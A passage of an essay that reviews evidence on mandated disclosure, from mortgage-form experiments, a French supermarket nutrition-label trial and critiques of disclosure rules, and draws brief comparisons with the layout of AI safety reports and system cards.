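| Interest rate | Yes | 32% | 20% |
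| Settlement charges | Yes | 23% | 8% |
| Monthly payment | Yes | 21% | 10% |
| APR | Yes | 20% | 5% |
| Cash due at closing | Yes | 20% | 17% |
| Total up-front cost | No | 87% | 22% |
| Amount of prepayment penalty | No | 95% | 42% |
| Balloon payment | Yes, but not highlighted | 30% | 30% |

Lacko and Pappalardo changed the content, wording and layout together, so the 19-point improvement was not due to layout alone. The largest gains came where the prototype included a figure that the old forms lacked. The first six rows are a fairer test, because both sets of forms contained those figures. The average error rate on these rows fell from 28% to 12%. Presenting the same facts more clearly therefore made a large difference, though some of it came from plainer terms, such as "loan amount" instead of "amount financed".

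The balloon payment, a large sum due at the end of a loan, is an important exception. On a sample prototype form, a borrower who took $189,313 would pay for ten years and then owe $190,568 in one final payment. The form gave this amount its own highlighted line on the first page and explained that the borrower would have to pay it. Even so, 30% of people using the prototype did not realise that their loan had a large balloon payment, the same share as with the old forms.

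With the existing forms, borrowers from subprime lenders scored almost as well as those from prime lenders, 59.6% compared with 62.0%. Loan complexity mattered more. The prototype raised scores by 22 points for complex loans and 16 for simple ones, which suggests that a good form helps most when a loan is easy to misunderstand. Lacko and Pappalardo recommend testing almost any disclosure on its readers before requiring it.

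The experiment is weaker evidence about how borrowers would choose. The share of people who misidentified the cheaper loan fell from 37% to 24%, but nobody was choosing a real mortgage. Real borrowers have more at stake, a stack of other papers to sign, and sometimes a lender who wants to confuse them. The experiment also could not show how lenders would respond. A lender might cut a fee that had become easy to see, or move the cost to a part of the loan that the form did not highlight.

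### Food labels in the laboratory and the shop

A French trial was a much harder test of the second effect, on choices. According to *Effects of front-of-pack nutrition labels on food purchases*, the trial's entry in the public registry ISRCTN, four groups of supermarkets each used a different label on the front of food packages, and a fifth group used none. The trial ran for ten weeks without the labels and ten weeks with them. Some labels gave separate information about nutrients, while others gave an overall rating.

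For *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2021) labelled 1,266 products in 60 supermarkets and analysed nearly 1.7 million purchases. The most effective label was Nutri-Score, which grades each food from A to E. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of foods in each category by 14% but had no measurable effect on purchases of the rest. The overall nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought improved by only 2.5%.

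Suppose a shop sold 300 labelled items a day, 100 of them from the healthiest third. If sales of those 100 rose by 14%, to 114, and other sales stayed the same, the healthiest third's share would rise from 33% to 36%. That might be worthwhile across a whole country, but few shoppers would notice a change in their own baskets.

The effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. In a laboratory, people usually compare a few products with the label in front of them, and they know that someone is studying their choices. Shoppers are often in a hurry, buying out of habit, keeping to a budget or looking after children. Kelley's study of music apps gave a smaller example of other influences on choice, as a famous brand outweighed the privacy checklist.

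Experiments on expert readers of medical abstracts and earnings releases mostly measured judgements made soon after reading, so they may also overstate effects on real decisions. A test of a new format for AI safety reports would have the same weakness if it only measured which model customers said they would choose.

The French trial could not show much about how manufacturers respond to labels, because they would have needed longer than ten weeks to change their recipes. To study this, researchers have to look at labels that have been compulsory for years.

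### The case against relying on disclosure

Legislators like disclosure rules because they are cheap and leave people free to choose. The best-known attack on them is Ben-Shahar and Schneider's *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), which spends 12 pages listing examples. One is a Californian rule that funeral directors must tell customers there is no evidence that a sealed casket preserves a body. Bubb's *TMI?* describes how Ben-Shahar and Schneider later imagined a day in the life of someone who reads every disclosure, pausing the morning news to read the fine print in a commercial and then studying the toaster's warning label at breakfast. Each rule may be reasonable, but people have only a few minutes to read all the disclosures. Experiments that give people one form in a quiet room leave out the other disclosures they would have to read.

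Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, reviewed the evidence from economics and psychology and found that people have limited attention, avoid unpleasant information and are slow to update their beliefs after bad news. Disclosure can even do harm. In one series of experiments, advisers with a conflict of interest gave advice that left people worse off when the conflict was disclosed than when it was kept secret, apparently because the advisers felt that a warning freed them to be less honest. These doubts are more persuasive because all three researchers call themselves strong supporters of disclosure.

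People also fail to notice what is missing, so they don't assume the worst when a seller stays silent, as in theory they should. Studios withhold films from critics when they expect bad reviews, yet these films do better at first than films that critics have panned. Makers of fattier salad dressings did not label them until American law required it, and their sales then fell. Both examples support compulsory fields over voluntary ones.

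The evidence that standard formats improve choices is thin, as Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge. In one experiment, older Americans received a letter comparing what drug insurance plans would cost them for their own prescriptions. Of the recipients, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% of the others, and the letter cut predicted costs by about $100 a year on average. But shorter prospectuses for investment funds, which still left investors to work out what the fees meant for them, had no measurable effect on which funds people chose.

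A little extra work can be enough to put people off using information. Until 1995, *US News* listed its top 25 universities by rank and the next 25 alphabetically, with each one's rank beside its name. Changes in rank among the second group had no effect under that format, but had a significant effect once the magazine listed all 50 in order, even though both formats gave the same information. Collecting three developers' scores from three differently organised AI safety reports takes far more work than finding ranks in an alphabetical list.

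Disclosure also tends to be weaker than rules about conduct. A 2009 American law required credit card companies to show customers how much they would save by paying off their balance within three years. This disclosure saved customers about $74 million a year, or roughly $24 for each person who changed their payments. The law's other measures, some of which also simplified disclosure, saved customers $20.8 billion a year by reducing late fees and similar charges. Loewenstein and colleagues caution that nobody has determined how much of that larger sum is due to disclosure.

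Defenders can reply that disclosure often changes how companies behave even when customers ignore it. After the US introduced energy labels for appliances, manufacturers' innovation responded more strongly to energy prices, although there is only weak evidence that shoppers used the labels. In Europe, so many appliances earned an A that regulators had to add A+ and A++, much as AI developers have to replace saturated benchmarks. Companies that received poor public ratings for toxic emissions later improved more than others.

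Loewenstein and colleagues call this the "telltale heart effect", after Edgar Allan Poe's story about a murderer who imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. Companies may overestimate how many people read their disclosures, or may feel guilty about what they have to disclose. The effect could fade once they learn that few customers care.

Companies can also respond in ways that look better than they are. Researchers compared the menus of five fast-food chains in places that required calorie counts with those of four chains elsewhere. The first group added more healthy main dishes, but the average calories in its main dishes did not fall relative to the others, presumably because its highest-calorie dishes gained calories. When Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades, hygiene improved, but inspectors also began to distort their scores.

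Disclosure can still be useful if people other than ordinary customers read it. A US rule requires employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals, and it seems to have more effect where a union can interpret the information and act on it. Reviewers such as Mowshowitz similarly interpret system cards, but they can't bargain with a developer as a union can with an employer.

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest making disclosure forms simpler and more standard, and dropping minor disclosures so that people notice the major ones. They expect dropping disclosures to be the hardest step, because the requirements come from so many lawmakers. They also distinguish facts that someone can verify, such as a car's fuel economy, from opinions that nobody can, such as a doctor's belief that a patient suits a clinical trial. Requiring people to disclose such opinions achieves little, because nobody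 can punish a false disclosure.

An outsider can rerun a benchmark from an AI safety report if they have the right access and a full description of the setup. The developer's conclusion that the remaining risk is low depends largely on judgement, so a standard layout would help readers find it but not check it.
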